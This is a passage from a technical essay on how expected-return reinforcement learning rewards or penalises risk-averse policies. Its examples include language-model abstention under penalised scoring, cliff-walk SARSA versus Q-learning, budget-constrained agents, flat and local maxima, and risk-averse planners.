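*Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam et al., 2025) tested how language models behave under this kind of scoring. Six models from the GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 families answered four-option questions from MedQA (medical licensing exams), MMLU (57 academic subjects) and GPQA. The prompt stated the points for a correct answer, a wrong answer and a refusal (always 0), and instructed the model to maximize its score. The main settings (correct/wrong) were +1/−8 and +1/−4, where a random guess loses points on average, and +4/−1 and +8/−1, where it gains them.

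The models responded little to the stakes. At +1/−8 on GPQA, on a scale where 1 means every answer is correct, the average score was −3.66 when the prompt did not state the scoring rule and −3.47 when it did. Refusing every question would have scored 0. Wu and colleagues also tested GPQA with the scoring in the bottom row of the table, where an answer can only lose points, and the models refused only 6% to 42% of the time. At +1/0, where refusing can never help, they still refused some questions.

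Risk attitudes toward the score cannot explain these last two results, because with only two possible scores, every increasing utility function ranks the options the same way. Refusals at +4/−1 or +8/−1 are harder to interpret. A risk-neutral model should answer even when it can only guess at random, since it would be right 25% of the time, but the cautious policy in the table would decline.

Wu and colleagues' explanation is that the models struggle to combine skills. When they replaced the exam question with a pure gamble, the refusal rate rose to between 93% and 99% in the setting where answering can only lose points. They then split the task into separate prompts for answering the question, estimating confidence and weighing the expected value. This raised the GPQA score at +1/−8 to −1.31. It lowered the score at +8/−1 from 0.41 to 0.36, because the models still refused questions worth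 guessing on. Two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, also needed the separate prompts, which raised o3-mini's GPQA score at +1/−8 from −1.74 to −0.52 and DeepSeek-R1's from −1.41 to −0.23.

Mohamadi and colleagues found that eleven more recent models declined to answer even less often. They stated penalties of up to 100 points for a wrong answer. At a 100-point penalty, a risk-neutral agent should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. The models typically declined less than 1% of the time, even though over 10% of their answers were wrong.

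Training with the third value changed behavior. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on logic puzzles with different penalties for wrong answers. With no penalty, it almost never declined and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With penalties between 1 and 5, it declined 5–10% of the easy puzzles and 60–95% of the hard ones, and wrong answers fell below 2%. On harder problems from the MATH benchmark, raising the penalty from 0 to 10 reduced a larger model's wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75% and increased the share of problems it declined from near zero to 34%.

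All of these runs maximized expected return, so the growing reluctance to answer does not require a concave utility over the reward. The penalty can have the same effect as a concave utility. For example, a risk-neutral learner with λ = 2.72 starts to answer at 73%, the same threshold as the CARA policy with α = 1 and λ = 1. A developer who wants caution about a score of +1, 0 or −1 can therefore build it into the reward, and expected-return training will then favor the cautious choices.

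GRPO compares each answer's reward with the group's average, so giving declined answers a third reward value changes what the model learns. In a group that contains only wrong and declined answers, binary scoring gives every answer 0 and produces no update. Under the +1/0/−1 scheme in *TruthRL* (2025), the declined answers score above the group's average and become more frequent. *KARL* (2026) finds that models learn to decline mainly from such groups. In a group of correct and declined answers, the declined answers score below average and become less frequent. Too large a penalty can overwhelm this balance. At λ = 20, the logic-puzzle model declined everything. Once every sampled answer is a refusal, training may stay stuck, for the same reason that batches without a coin flip leave the $40 policy unchanged.

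### What pass-or-fail training can still change

The two-value result covers risk aversion over the return, but not caution over a quantity that the grade only summarizes. Suppose a task offers the sure $40 or the coin flip for $100, and a grader passes any result of at least $60. The $40 always fails and the flip passes half the time, so training removes the caution about dollars. If the pass mark is $30 instead, the $40 always passes, so training reinforces that caution. In both cases, the gradient changes how the model chooses between sums of money without favoring or penalizing risk aversion over the grade itself.

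Because parameters are shared, habits learned on graded tasks can also affect other choices. Mohamadi and colleagues cite several studies in which models trained with verifiable rewards were worse than their base models at declining to answer when they should. They suspect that thousands of training steps without a penalty for wrong guesses left the models with a habit of answering that persists even when a penalty is stated. Such a habit would change how a model treats gambles, even though the original training did not favor any risk attitude toward the reward.

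The evidence on choices between monetary gambles is less clear. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) found in *Mind the (DH) Gap!* that open models trained for mathematical reasoning chose more like expected-payoff maximizers than conversational models did. But when they compared checkpoints from successive stages of training, they saw no systematic effect of the stage with verifiable rewards. They suggest that the difference may come from the earlier supervised stage, in which models learn from worked examples.

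Finally, risk aversion can affect an agent's choices across a set of pass-or-fail tasks even if it doesn't on any single task. Suppose a model has to write ten programs that use the same undocumented library. A careful approach passes each one 60% of the time, independently of the others. The model could instead guess how the library works, with a 65% chance that the guess is right and all ten programs pass, and a 35% chance that it is wrong and they all fail. If each program is graded separately, the guess is better under every increasing utility function, and training favors it. But for an agent with CARA utility over the total number of passes and α = 0.1 per pass, the careful approach has a certainty equivalent of 5.88 passes and the guess only 5.29. The agent therefore prefers the careful approach, which averages half a pass fewer, so training again penalizes its risk aversion.

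When a model is trained on several questions, the learning rule can favor some policies over others with the same expected number of passes. Suppose there are two independent questions, and one policy answers each correctly half the time, while another succeeds 90% of the time on one and 10% on the other. Both average one pass, but the variance of the total is 0.5 for the even policy and 0.18 for the uneven one, so an agent that is risk-averse about total passes prefers the uneven policy. REINFORCE ranks the two policies equally, as does GRPO in the idealized form that Davis and Recht analyze. They also show that rejection sampling, which trains only on the model's correct answers, approximately maximizes the average logarithm of the probability of a correct answer. The logarithm is concave in each question's probability, not in the total number of passes, so this objective favors the even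 policy, the opposite of the choice a risk-averse agent would make.

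## Tasks in which the cautious choice has the higher average

In tasks with more than two possible returns, caution can lower the average return, but often it doesn't. The sure $55 offered against the coin flip was one example, and longer tasks where the steadier course of action earns more on average are another. In these cases, ordinary training does not push a policy to become less cautious.

### Second-order stochastic dominance

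One condition guarantees agreement for every degree of risk aversion at once. Option A has *second-order stochastic dominance* over option B if A's average shortfall below a target is no larger than B's, whatever the target x:

E[max(x − A, 0)] ≤ E[max(x − B, 0)] for every x.

A payoff that reaches the target has a shortfall of zero. With a target of $80, the sure $55 falls short by $25. The coin flip falls short by $80 half the time, or $40 on average. The sure sum also has a smaller average shortfall at every other target above zero, so it dominates the flip. More generally, a sure sum dominates any gamble whose average is no higher.

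Suppose an agent's utility rises one for one with money up to x and is flat above x. Its expected utility is x minus the average shortfall below x. Because A dominates B, A's average shortfall is no larger than B's, so the agent weakly prefers A. Adding up such capped functions, with different caps and positive weights, produces any increasing concave utility over a bounded range of payoffs, so an agent with any such utility also weakly prefers A. When x is above every possible payoff, the average shortfall is x minus the average payoff, so A's average payoff must be at least as high as B's.

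If a mean-optimal option dominates all the others, every risk-averse agent can therefore choose it without giving up any return. A higher average alone does not guarantee this. The CARA agent with α = 0.01 takes a 75% chance of $600 over a sure $5, but an agent with α above about 0.28 takes the $5 despite its much lower average. The gamble does not dominate the sure $5 because it can pay nothing, which leaves it short of a $5 target by $1.25 on average, while the sure $5 always meets that target.

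### How large a lead is enough

For a CARA agent with a known α, a large enough lead in the average can replace dominance. Let X be a gamble whose payoffs all lie in an interval of length R, and define

K(s) = ln E[exp(−sX)].

At s = 0, this function is zero and its slope is −E[X]. Its second derivative at any s is the variance that X would have if each outcome's probability were reweighted in proportion to exp(−sx). Reweighting leaves the outcomes inside the same interval, and no variable on an interval of length R has a variance above R²/4, because no outcome is more than R/2 from the midpoint. Integrating twice from zero to α gives Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality in probability theory:

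K(α) ≤ −αE[X] + α²R²/8.

The certainty equivalent of X is −K(α)/α, so

CE(X) ≥ E[X] − αR²/8.

In other words, the risk premium is at most αR²/8. Now let M be the mean-optimal option, R the range of its returns and B any other option. If M's average exceeds B's by more than αR²/8, then

CE(M) ≥ E[M] − αR²/8 > E[B] ≥ CE(B),

and the CARA agent chooses M as well. Only M's range matters, since B's certainty equivalent can never exceed B's average.

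For the $100 coin flip and α = 0.01, the bound is 0.01 × 10,000/8, or $12.50, and the actual premium is $12.01. They are close because the flip puts half its probability at each end of its range, which gives the largest variance possible for that range. The condition guarantees that the cautious agent takes the flip over any sure sum below $37.50, and the actual limit is $37.99. The same formula can be used to find a limit on α. The flip averages $10 more than a sure $40, so any agent with α below 8 × 10/100², or 0.008, takes the flip. The exact limit is about 0.0082.

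The bound is much less useful when α times R is large. For the chance of $600, the bound is $450 while the actual premium is about $312, and the bound is slightly too high to guarantee that the agent prefers the gamble to $5. The bound also gets worse in long tasks if R is the range of the total return. A hundred independent coin flips have a range of $10,000, which makes the bound $125,000, although the premium is only about $1,201. Under CARA, the premiums of independent gambles add up, so a developer can check unrelated choices one at a time. If each choice is between the flip and a sure $30, the flip's average is $20 higher, which exceeds the $12.50 bound for one flip, so the cautious agent flips all hundred times.

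### A grid where the risky routes pay less

*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) uses a small grid task to study risk-seeking agents. The agent starts in the top-left corner and can move only right or down, and every route ends after three moves. Some cells give exactly 1 point. Others give 1.5 points or nothing with equal probability, for an average of 0.75. The figures below ignore the discount factor of 0.997, which lowers all returns slightly.

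| Random cells on the route | Number of routes | Average return | Worst and best return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 and 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.75 | 2 and 3.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 1 and 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 2.25 | 0 and 4.5 |

The two routes without random cells return 3 for certain. No other way of moving through the grid has a higher average, even one that reacts to rewards already received. Every risk-averse agent therefore takes one of these two routes, as does a risk-neutral agent. The bound gives the same answer because the best option has a range of zero, so any lead in average return is enough for a risk-averse agent to prefer it.

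Training for expected return on this grid therefore penalizes risk-seeking rather than caution. An agent that maximizes only its best outcomes goes straight down for a one-in-eight chance of 4.5 points and gives up an average of 0.75 points. Ávila Pires and colleagues trained an agent to maximize the average of a top fraction of its returns. When that fraction was 10% or less, the agent reached the maximum of about 4.5 in roughly one run in eight. Its return was zero in only about 3% of runs, because it keeps track of its past rewards and stops aiming for the maximum after an early failure. In this implementation, it then moved at random, which often led it to a cell with a sure reward.

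With the fraction close to 100%, the agent should have been risk-neutral and earned about 2.99 after discounting. It averaged only 2.6, which Ávila Pires and colleagues attribute to approximation errors. Even in a task where the cautious and risk-neutral choices agree, a particular learner may fail to find the best route.

The top row would still be best if every random cell always paid its average of 0.75, but a higher average could change that. Suppose the random cells paid either 2.2 points or nothing, for an average of 1.1. The mean-optimal policy would then go straight down and average 3.3 points. A CARA policy with α = 1 would value each random cell at 0.59 and still take a sure route for 3 points, so expected-return training would penalize it for giving up 0.3 points on average.

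Another grid in the same work has this second structure. A cell worth 3 points is behind cells that deduct 2 points half the time, and a cell worth 1 point can be reached safely. The 3-point cell has the higher average, so the optimal risk-neutral agent goes there, while a sufficiently risk-averse one takes the safe point. A policy that always takes the safe route in the first grid may be risk-averse or risk-neutral, and a developer would need a task like the second to tell which.

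### A longer walk away from a cliff

Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), uses a task in which the agent's own random moves create the danger. An agent walks from the bottom-left corner of a grid to the bottom-right corner, and the cells between the two corners are a cliff. The agent loses 1 point for each step and 100 points for stepping off the cliff, which also sends it back to the start. A version of the code in *Numerical Computing with Python* uses 4 rows and 12 columns, no discounting and an exploration rate of 0.1. The agent therefore has a 10% chance at every step of picking at random from the four directions, which gives each wrong direction a 2.5% chance.

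The shortest route runs along the edge of the cliff and takes 13 steps. Walking one row higher takes 15, and the top row takes 17. Without random moves, the agent would lose one point per step, so the shortest route would be best, but random moves change the order. The last two columns below are approximate calculations for an agent that keeps exploring at a rate of 0.1 and heads back toward the goal after each stray move.

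| Route | Steps | Return without random moves | Average return with them | Chance of at least one fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Along the edge | 13 | −13 | −46 to −52 | about 25% |
| One row higher | 15 | −15 | −21 | about 4% |
| Top row | 17 | −17 | −22 | about 3% |

The edge route has a range because its average depends on how ties are broken. After a stray step upward, going right and going down are equally short, but going down means more time beside the cliff. Either way, the edge route is the shortest and has by far the worst average. It becomes the best only if the exploration rate drops below roughly 0.8%.

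Two well-known learning rules respond to this danger differently. Both keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the return that follows action a in situation s, and both adjust it after every step toward the reward just received plus an estimate for the next situation s′:

SARSA: r + Q(s′, a′)

Q-learning: r + max Q(s′, a)

In SARSA, a′ is the action the agent actually takes next, including random ones. Q-learning uses the best available action whether or not the agent takes it. Consider a cell beside the cliff with ten steps left to the goal. If no random moves followed, the best action there would be worth −10, the two harmless mistakes −12 each, and the step off the cliff −113. Q-learning therefore gives the cell a value of −10. SARSA averages over the actions the exploring agent takes, which gives −12.7 even before counting the danger in later cells. SARSA's value for this one cell is thus 2.7 points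 lower than Q-learning's, while walking one row higher adds only two steps to the whole route.

Q-learning therefore learns the route along the edge and keeps falling off while it explores. SARSA learns a longer route through the upper part of the grid. Sutton and Barto plot the reward per episode over 500 episodes, and SARSA earns more, even though Q-learning has learned the shortest route.

SARSA's detour is close to mean-optimal for an agent that has to keep exploring. Since J includes the effects of the policy's own random choices, a policy gradient would also favor the detour as long as something held the exploration rate at 0.1. Risk-averse agents have even more reason to avoid the path along the edge, since it has a lower average return and more frequent falls. But the top row averages about a point less than the row below it, and a sufficiently risk-averse agent would accept that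 loss for a slightly smaller chance of falling, while a risk-neutral agent would not. SARSA also often ends up on the top row, possibly because of noise in its estimates, which is a separate source of caution.

*CPSC 422, Lecture 10* (University of British Columbia, 2021) has a smaller example in which SARSA, acting greedily 80% of the time, also picks the route that avoids a −100 penalty. It describes this policy as safer "but non-optimal", which is right only if the agent will eventually stop making random moves.

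The detour has the higher average here only because exploration causes stray moves. Sutton and Barto note that both methods end up on the shortest route if the exploration rate falls gradually to zero. If a developer instead switched exploration off all at once and stopped training, SARSA's policy would keep the detour and lose two to four points on every walk. A policy-gradient learner that can reduce its own randomness would have less reason to take the detour as its choices became more deterministic. On a slippery floor, however, the environment causes the stray moves, so the detour would still have the highest average return after training ended.

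### Agents that can run out of budget

In the grid and the cliff walk, the best choice does not depend on how well the agent has done so far. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, study agents for whom it does. The agent starts with a budget b, and every reward R, positive or negative, changes the budget. If the budget reaches zero, the task ends and the agent collects nothing more. It cannot lose more than it has, so the reward that counts is

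max(−b, R).

The agent maximizes the expected sum of these clipped rewards over a fixed number of rounds. No concave utility enters anywhere, and the objective is ordinary expected return. For the optimal policy, the value of budget b in round t is

v_t(b) = max over actions of { E[max(−b, R)] + E[v_{t+1}(b′)] },

where b′ is the budget after this round and the value of an empty budget is zero. The two terms pull in opposite directions. Clipping hides part of every large loss, which makes gambles more attractive. The second term is zero once the budget has run out, which makes staying in the task more valuable when many rounds remain.

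Jarne Ornia and colleagues use the running example of an AI assistant whose budget is the user's accumulated satisfaction. If the budget falls to zero, the user ends the conversation. The assistant can ask for more detail, give a moderate answer or give an extremely detailed one.

| Reply | Possible rewards | Average | Average after clipping, b = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for detail | +1 always | 1 | 1 |
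| Moderate answer | +10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
| Extreme answer | +10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

With one round left and a budget of 10, the extreme answer has the highest expected return. The assistant loses the same 10 points in either bad outcome, and the extreme answer is less likely to produce one. In the final round, the extreme answer is better at any budget below 50. Above 50, the possible loss of up to 100 points is large enough to make the moderate answer better.

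With many rounds left, the same objective favors caution. Suppose continuing the conversation is worth V points whatever the budget. At a budget of 10, asking for detail gives 1 + V. The extreme answer gives 10 + V with a probability of 95% and −10 otherwise, for an average of 9 + 0.95V. Asking is better on average once V exceeds 160, which is about 23 rounds at 7 points each. In the full model, a successful answer also raises the budget. This makes gambling early more valuable, so asking becomes better only at a higher number of rounds. Jarne Ornia and colleagues find that, at low budgets, the assistant stops choosing the extreme answer between 100 and 200 rounds.

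Both effects have been proved in general form. At low budgets, caution is optimal if the safe action's added chance of surviving the round, times the highest future value, is at least the immediate reward it gives up plus the gap between the highest and lowest future values. Near the end, when little future value is left to protect, risk-seeking is optimal at sufficiently low budgets. At high budgets neither effect matters, and the agent takes the action with the highest unclipped average. A budget equal to the number of remaining rounds times the largest possible reward or loss is always high enough. A randomly generated problem with ten actions showed the same pattern as the assistant.

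Jarne Ornia and colleagues call an action risk-averse if it has the highest chance of survival, which they note differs from the usual definition based on curved utility functions. An agent that asks for detail because V is 200 is risk-neutral over its return, and expected-return training reinforces its choice. In the simplified example, a CARA agent with α = 0.01 would ask for detail whenever V exceeds about 86. When V is between 86 and 160, the CARA agent asks for detail but a risk-neutral agent doesn't, and training penalizes the CARA agent. At V = 100, the CARA agent's choice lowers its average return by 3 points.

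A second example leads to risk-seeking that looks irrational at first. The player has $1 and can flip a silver coin that always pays $1 or a golden coin that wins or loses $10 with equal probability. The silver coin is safer and has the higher average, $1 against $0, but a player with $1 can lose only that dollar. In a three-round game, the expected final budget is $6.875 after starting with the golden coin and $6.50 after starting with the silver one. In a ten-round game, it is $10 for gold and $11 for silver. Working backward from the last round shows that gold is at least as good a first move in games of up to eight rounds, with several exact ties, and that silver is strictly better from nine rounds on. A developer who trained a policy only on very short games could therefore teach it a gamble that would be a mistake in longer ones.

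Jarne Ornia and colleagues also gave the coin game to five language models available in 2025. All of them chose silver in the ten-round game. In the three-round game, three reasoning models (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose gold when the prompt let them think at length and silver when it told them to answer quickly. Two models without extended reasoning chose silver. They present this as a qualitative check, not as statistical evidence. Another reason for caution is that Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the right first move in the ten-round game using the wrong values. Its calculation counted the full $10 loss in the last round, although a poor player cannot lose that much.

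The assistant is cautious because the conversation can end early, and it takes gambles that its deployer would refuse because its losses are clipped. Without the budget, the conversation would never end early and every loss would count in full, so the assistant would give the moderate answer every time and average 7 points. If the conversation still ended at zero but the full loss counted, as it may for the deployer, the moderate answer would be best with one round left. With more rounds left, asking for detail would become optimal at V = 70 instead of 160.

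Larger penalties do not fix the first problem. If the developer changed the reward for a disastrous answer from −100 to −1,000, an assistant with a budget of 10 would still lose only 10 and choose the extreme answer. Jarne Ornia and colleagues conclude that the developer has to make a safe alternative more rewarding. In the one-round example, asking for detail would need a bonus of more than 8 points to have the highest average reward.

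## Ties, shallow maxima and local maxima

Some cautious choices leave the expected return J unchanged, and others lower it so little that the loss is hard to measure. How strongly training pushes a policy toward or away from caution depends on the slope of J at that policy. Even well below its maximum, J can be flat or increase toward the cautious choice.

### Options with equal averages

Suppose the policy chooses between the $100 coin flip and a sure $50. Both average $50, so J is $50 whatever the probability p of taking the sure sum, and the gradient is zero everywhere. Policies that take the sure sum 99% of the time or 1% of the time both have the highest expected return available. *Robustness and risk management via distributional dynamic programming* (2021) describes this indifference to risk as an inherent feature of standard methods.

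Options with the same average can differ greatly in risk. *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning* (Lepel and Barakat, 2024) compares a sure $100 with a 1% chance of $10,000. For a CARA agent with α = 0.01, the gamble is worth only about $1, so its risk premium is about $99. Yet the agent gives up no expected return by taking the sure $100. People tend to take the sure sum here but prefer the gamble when the same amounts are losses. Cumulative prospect theory, a model of human choice, is meant to capture this pattern. Because the averages are equal in both versions, training on dollars would neither encourage nor discourage either preference.

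Lepel and Barakat also use a grid with a deliberate tie to test how well their learning method scales to larger tasks. The agent starts in the top-right corner of an n × n grid and can move in four directions. Each move subtracts 1/n from the reward, and an attempt to leave the grid subtracts 2/n. The run ends when the agent reaches the diagonal opposite the starting corner. All cells on that diagonal have the same average reward m but differ in risk, and the one in the center of the grid always gives exactly m.

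The cost of moving does not break the tie, because every cell on the diagonal is n − 1 moves from the start. A move up or right wastes 2/n wherever it happens. Either the agent moves away from the diagonal and needs another move to make up the distance, or it hits the edge and pays double. The expected return is therefore

J = m − (n − 1)/n − (2/n) · E[number of moves up or right].

The cell where the agent ends up does not appear in this formula. The last term is zero for every policy that moves only left and down, so these policies all have the same J, and the derivative of J is zero in every direction within this set. Since the gradient of J is the sum of the gradients of the certainty equivalent and the premium, these two gradients cancel exactly along those directions. A risk-averse learner would head for the center, while the exact expected-return gradient leaves the mix of destinations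 unchanged. If training on another task shifted the policy from the center to a risky cell, the gradient on this grid would not bring it back. Only noise in individual updates could move the policy along the tie.

The tie is not exact while the policy still wastes moves. Lepel and Barakat's initial policy picks each direction a quarter of the time. In a 5 × 5 grid, assuming a failed attempt to leave keeps the agent in place, this policy wastes about 4.4 moves from an edge cell two steps from the diagonal and about 5.0 from the interior cell at the same distance, because no edge stops it from drifting farther away there. Early training therefore slightly favors routes along the edges, which lead away from the sure reward in the center. This preference disappears as the policy stops wasting moves, but the policy keeps the mix of destinations it has by then.

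Any difference in the averages restores some pressure, although the policy may change very slowly. A sure $49.99 is one cent less than the flip's average, and the one-parameter policy takes about 10,800 units of time to go from p = 0.99 to p = 0.5, compared with 10.8 for a sure $40.

A second grid in the same work has no such tie. It has 4 rows and 4 columns, with 5 points in the bottom-left corner and 6 in the bottom-right. Each move into an empty cell gives −1 or +0.8 points with equal probability, for an average of −0.1. From the left-hand column, the 6 points are three moves farther away than the 5. A risk-neutral agent still goes for the 6, because the three extra moves lose only 0.3 points on average. A CARA agent with α = 1 values each extra move at −0.46 points, so it takes the 5 and gives up an average of 0.7 points. From the other columns, both agents go for the 6. Expected-return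 training would therefore penalize this agent's caution only in the left-hand column.

### A cautious choice near a flat peak

When a policy chooses a quantity instead of one of a few actions, near-ties are common. Suppose it chooses the size x of an investment, with an average return of

J(x) = −½h(x − 10)².

The average is highest at x = 10, and a larger h means that it falls more steeply on either side. If the return is normally distributed with a standard deviation of x, the premium of a CARA agent is ½λx², where λ is the agent's α. The certainty equivalent is highest where the slope of J, h(10 − x), equals the slope of the premium, λx. The cautious choice is therefore

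x = 10h/(h + λ).

With h = 1 and λ = 0.1, the agent chooses x = 9.09, where the premium is 4.13 and the forgone return is 0.41. In this example, the forgone return is always λ/h times the premium, which is one tenth of the premium with these values.

| λ | Cautious x | Premium there | Forgone return | Slope of J there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 9.09 | 4.13 | 0.41 | 0.91 |
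| 0.01 | 9.90 | 0.49 | 0.0049 | 0.099 |
| 0.001 | 9.99 | 0.050 | 0.00005 | 0.010 |

For small λ, the premium is about 50λ, the slope of J is about 10λ, and the forgone return is about 50λ²/h. The premium and the slope are first order in λ and the forgone return is second order, so making λ ten times smaller makes the premium and the slope about ten times smaller but the forgone return about a hundred times smaller.

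The same happens near any smooth interior maximum of J at which the premium is still changing. Because J is flat at its peak, a small step toward lower risk barely reduces J but lowers the premium noticeably. In the example, moving from 10 to 9.09 lowers the premium from 5 to 4.13. This reduction of 0.87 is the earlier upper bound on the forgone return. The actual forgone return is a little under half of this bound, and the fraction approaches half as λ shrinks.

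Training can still remove the caution despite such a small loss, because the slope at x = 9.09 is 0.91, which is far from zero. If x is the parameter and follows the gradient, then dx/dt = h(10 − x), and the gap between x and 10 shrinks in proportion to exp(−ht). At h = 1, half the gap closes in 0.69 units of time and 99% of it in 4.6. The agent's λ affects the initial size of the gap but not the rate at which it closes, which depends only on h.

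The forgone return is therefore a poor guide to how long caution will last. The next table keeps λ at 0.1 and varies h.

| h | Cautious x | Forgone return | Slope of J there | Time to close half the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.90 | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 9.09 | 0.41 | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 1.25 | 0.50 | 6.9 |
| 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.41 | 0.091 | 69 |
| 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.0099 | 693 |

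The forgone return is 0.41 at both h = 1 and h = 0.01, yet caution takes a hundred times as long to erode at h = 0.01. The cautious agent invests nearly as much as a risk-neutral one when the peak is sharp, because investing less would forgo much more return, but it invests almost nothing when the peak is very shallow. As h approaches zero, the task approaches an exact tie, where the agent is extremely cautious but forgoes almost no return and faces almost no pressure to become less cautious.

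Small losses are also hard to detect. At h = 1 and λ = 0.1, the return from a single run has a standard deviation of about 9 for the cautious policy and 10 for the mean-optimal one. A developer would need about 4,300 runs of each policy before the 0.41 difference in mean return reached two standard errors. Measuring x directly would show the change in far fewer runs.

### Training that ends on a lower peak

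If J has more than one peak, training can stop at one that is not the highest. This does not happen with exact gradients in a one-step task with a separate softmax parameter for each action. It can happen when one parameter controls several choices. Maddison, Lawson and colleagues (2017), in *Particle Value Functions*, give an example with two states and two time steps. At each step, the agent either remains in its current state or leaves it. The policy cannot tell the states apart, so it remains with the same probability p both times. Its expected return is

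J(p) = 1.5p² − 2p + 1.

J has two local maxima, 1 at p = 0 and 0.5 at p = 1. Its slope, 3p − 2, is zero at p = 2/3, where J has its minimum of 0.33. From any starting point above 2/3, gradient ascent raises p to 1, where J stays 0.5 below its global maximum.

The valley comes from the average returns that the polynomial implies: 1 for leaving twice, 0.5 for remaining twice, and averages that add up to zero for the two mixed sequences. A policy that usually remains can therefore gain only by leaving at both steps, but leaving slightly more often mostly produces mixed sequences, which are worse on average.

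The lower peak need not be the safer one. If the moves and rewards are not random, both ends give a certain return, and the trapped policy receives 0.5 instead of 1. No agent that prefers more to less would choose that. J would have the same shape if leaving twice returned 2 or 0 with equal probability. A CARA agent with α = 2 values that gamble at 0.34, so it prefers the sure 0.5. Ordinary training that started above 2/3 would then move toward the cautious choice and stay there, even though its expected return is half a point lower. If remaining twice were the gamble instead, returning 1 or 0 with equal probability, the policy would be stuck with an option that is both riskier and worse on average.

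Changing the attitude to risk used in training can also change where training ends. Maddison and colleagues use Nass and colleagues' exponential objective with the sign of its parameter reversed, so a positive β is risk-seeking and a negative β is risk-averse. As β grows, the range of starting points that lead to p = 0 expands toward the whole interval. If both mixed sequences always return zero, the dividing point is (y + 1)/(y + 2), where y = exp(β/2). This is 0.62 at β = −1, 0.67 at β = 0 and 0.79 at β = 2. In this version, a risk-averse learner is more likely than an ordinary one to get stuck on the lower peak, although both peaks are equally safe.

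Maddison and colleagues also trained agents on a cliff walk in which they are likely to get stuck in the safer behavior. A fall gives −100 and ends any further reward, reaching the goal gives +100, and every other move costs 1. The run lasts 24 moves, and every move is deterministic. The best route takes 13 moves and returns 88, while wandering away from the cliff for the whole run returns −24. Heading for the goal has a higher average return than wandering only if the agent succeeds at least 40% of the time, ignoring the cost of moves before a fall. A policy that still moves at random mostly falls, so early in training, heading for the goal returns less on average than wandering.

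REINFORCE on expected return never solved this task, even when Maddison and colleagues averaged over 64 independent agents per update. Their alternative method runs a few interacting copies of the agent, and copies that receive high rewards tend to replace the others. With risk-seeking settings, it eventually reached the goal. REINFORCE may have failed because of a nearly flat region with too few successes to learn from, rather than a strict local maximum. The effect on caution is similar either way, because training does not reward taking the risky route until the agent is already fairly good at it.

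### Risk-neutral planners with lower averages

*RAPTOR* (Patton, Gimelfarb and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments in which planners that optimized for average return got a lower average than risk-averse planners. All the planners had a mathematical model of the task and improved their actions by differentiating simulated returns. The risk-averse ones maximized the return's mean plus β/2 times its variance, with a negative β. Both kinds were tested as a straight-line plan, which fixes all actions in advance, and as a reactive policy, a neural network that chooses each action after observing the current state.

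| Task | Steps per run | β of the risk-averse planners | Planner with the higher average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, straight-line plan | 20 | −1,000 | Risk-averse |
| Navigation, reactive policy | 20 | −1,000 | Risk-neutral |
| Reservoir, both forms | 50 | −100 | Risk-averse |
| Heating, both forms | 125 | −40 | Risk-averse |

In the reservoir task, the planner controls the flow of water between five reservoirs under random rainfall. The reward is zero while the levels stay within a safe range and negative outside it. *End-to-End Risk-Aware Planning by Gradient Descent* (Patton, Jeong and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the work, sets the penalty at 50 per unit above the range and 0.005 per unit below it. In the heating task, the planner warms five rooms. The reward penalizes the use of hot air and deviations from a target temperature, with a large extra penalty whenever a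 room falls below a threshold. The target is close to the threshold because heating is expensive.

Patton and colleagues simulated 250,000 runs per planner for the reservoirs and 10,000 for the rooms. In both tasks, the risk-averse planners' returns were higher on average and varied less. The risk-averse straight-line plan kept the water lower than the risk-neutral one did, and the risk-averse reactive policy kept the rooms consistently warm. The risk-neutral planners saved energy by holding the rooms near the threshold, but random fluctuations often took them below it. Patton and colleagues attribute the higher averages to the risk-averse planners staying well inside the safe bounds, where no penalties apply.

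That explains why the cautious policies did well, but not why the risk-neutral planners failed to find them. Expected return already includes the penalties. For each form, both planners searched the same set of plans or policies, so a planner that had maximized the average return could not have scored a lower average than the other. The risk-neutral planners must have stopped short of the maximum. Tuning that favored the new method is an unlikely reason, because Patton and colleagues chose the learning rates and other settings for the risk-neutral planners and reused them for the risk-averse ones.

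In the heating task, the reward formula suggests a specific reason. The extra penalty is a fixed amount that switches on at the threshold, so its slope is zero on either side, and a planner that differentiates simulated returns gets no gradient from it. Suppose a room's temperature varies around the planned level with a standard deviation of 1 degree, the plan is half a degree above the threshold and the penalty is 100. Raising the planned level then lowers the expected penalty by about 35 points per degree, but the average of the simulated slopes includes none of this. Unless the code smoothed the jump, the penalty had no effect on the risk-neutral planner. REINFORCE would not have this problem, because it multiplies the score by the return, including penalties.

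The risk-averse objective restores the penalty's influence. *A Distributional Framework for Risk-Sensitive End-to-End Planning in Continuous MDPs* (Patton, Jeong and colleagues) shows that a risk-neutral planner weights the slope of every simulated return equally. The mean-variance objective uses weights proportional to 1 + β(v − v̄), where v is the return of the run and v̄ the average over runs. At β = −40, a run one point below average gets a weight of 41, and a run one point above gets −39. Runs with cold rooms have low returns because of the penalty, so they get large weights, and their slopes push the plan toward more heating.

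The jump cannot explain the reservoir result, because the reservoir penalty grows continuously from zero. For a single reservoir, releasing one more unit of water reduces the expected penalty by 50 times the probability of an overflow and raises it by 0.005 times the probability of a shortage. A risk-neutral planner should therefore keep lowering the level until an overflow is 10,000 times less likely than a shortage. The higher level in the risk-neutral straight-line plan suggests that training had not reached that point after 501 updates. Slow progress or a local maximum could explain this.

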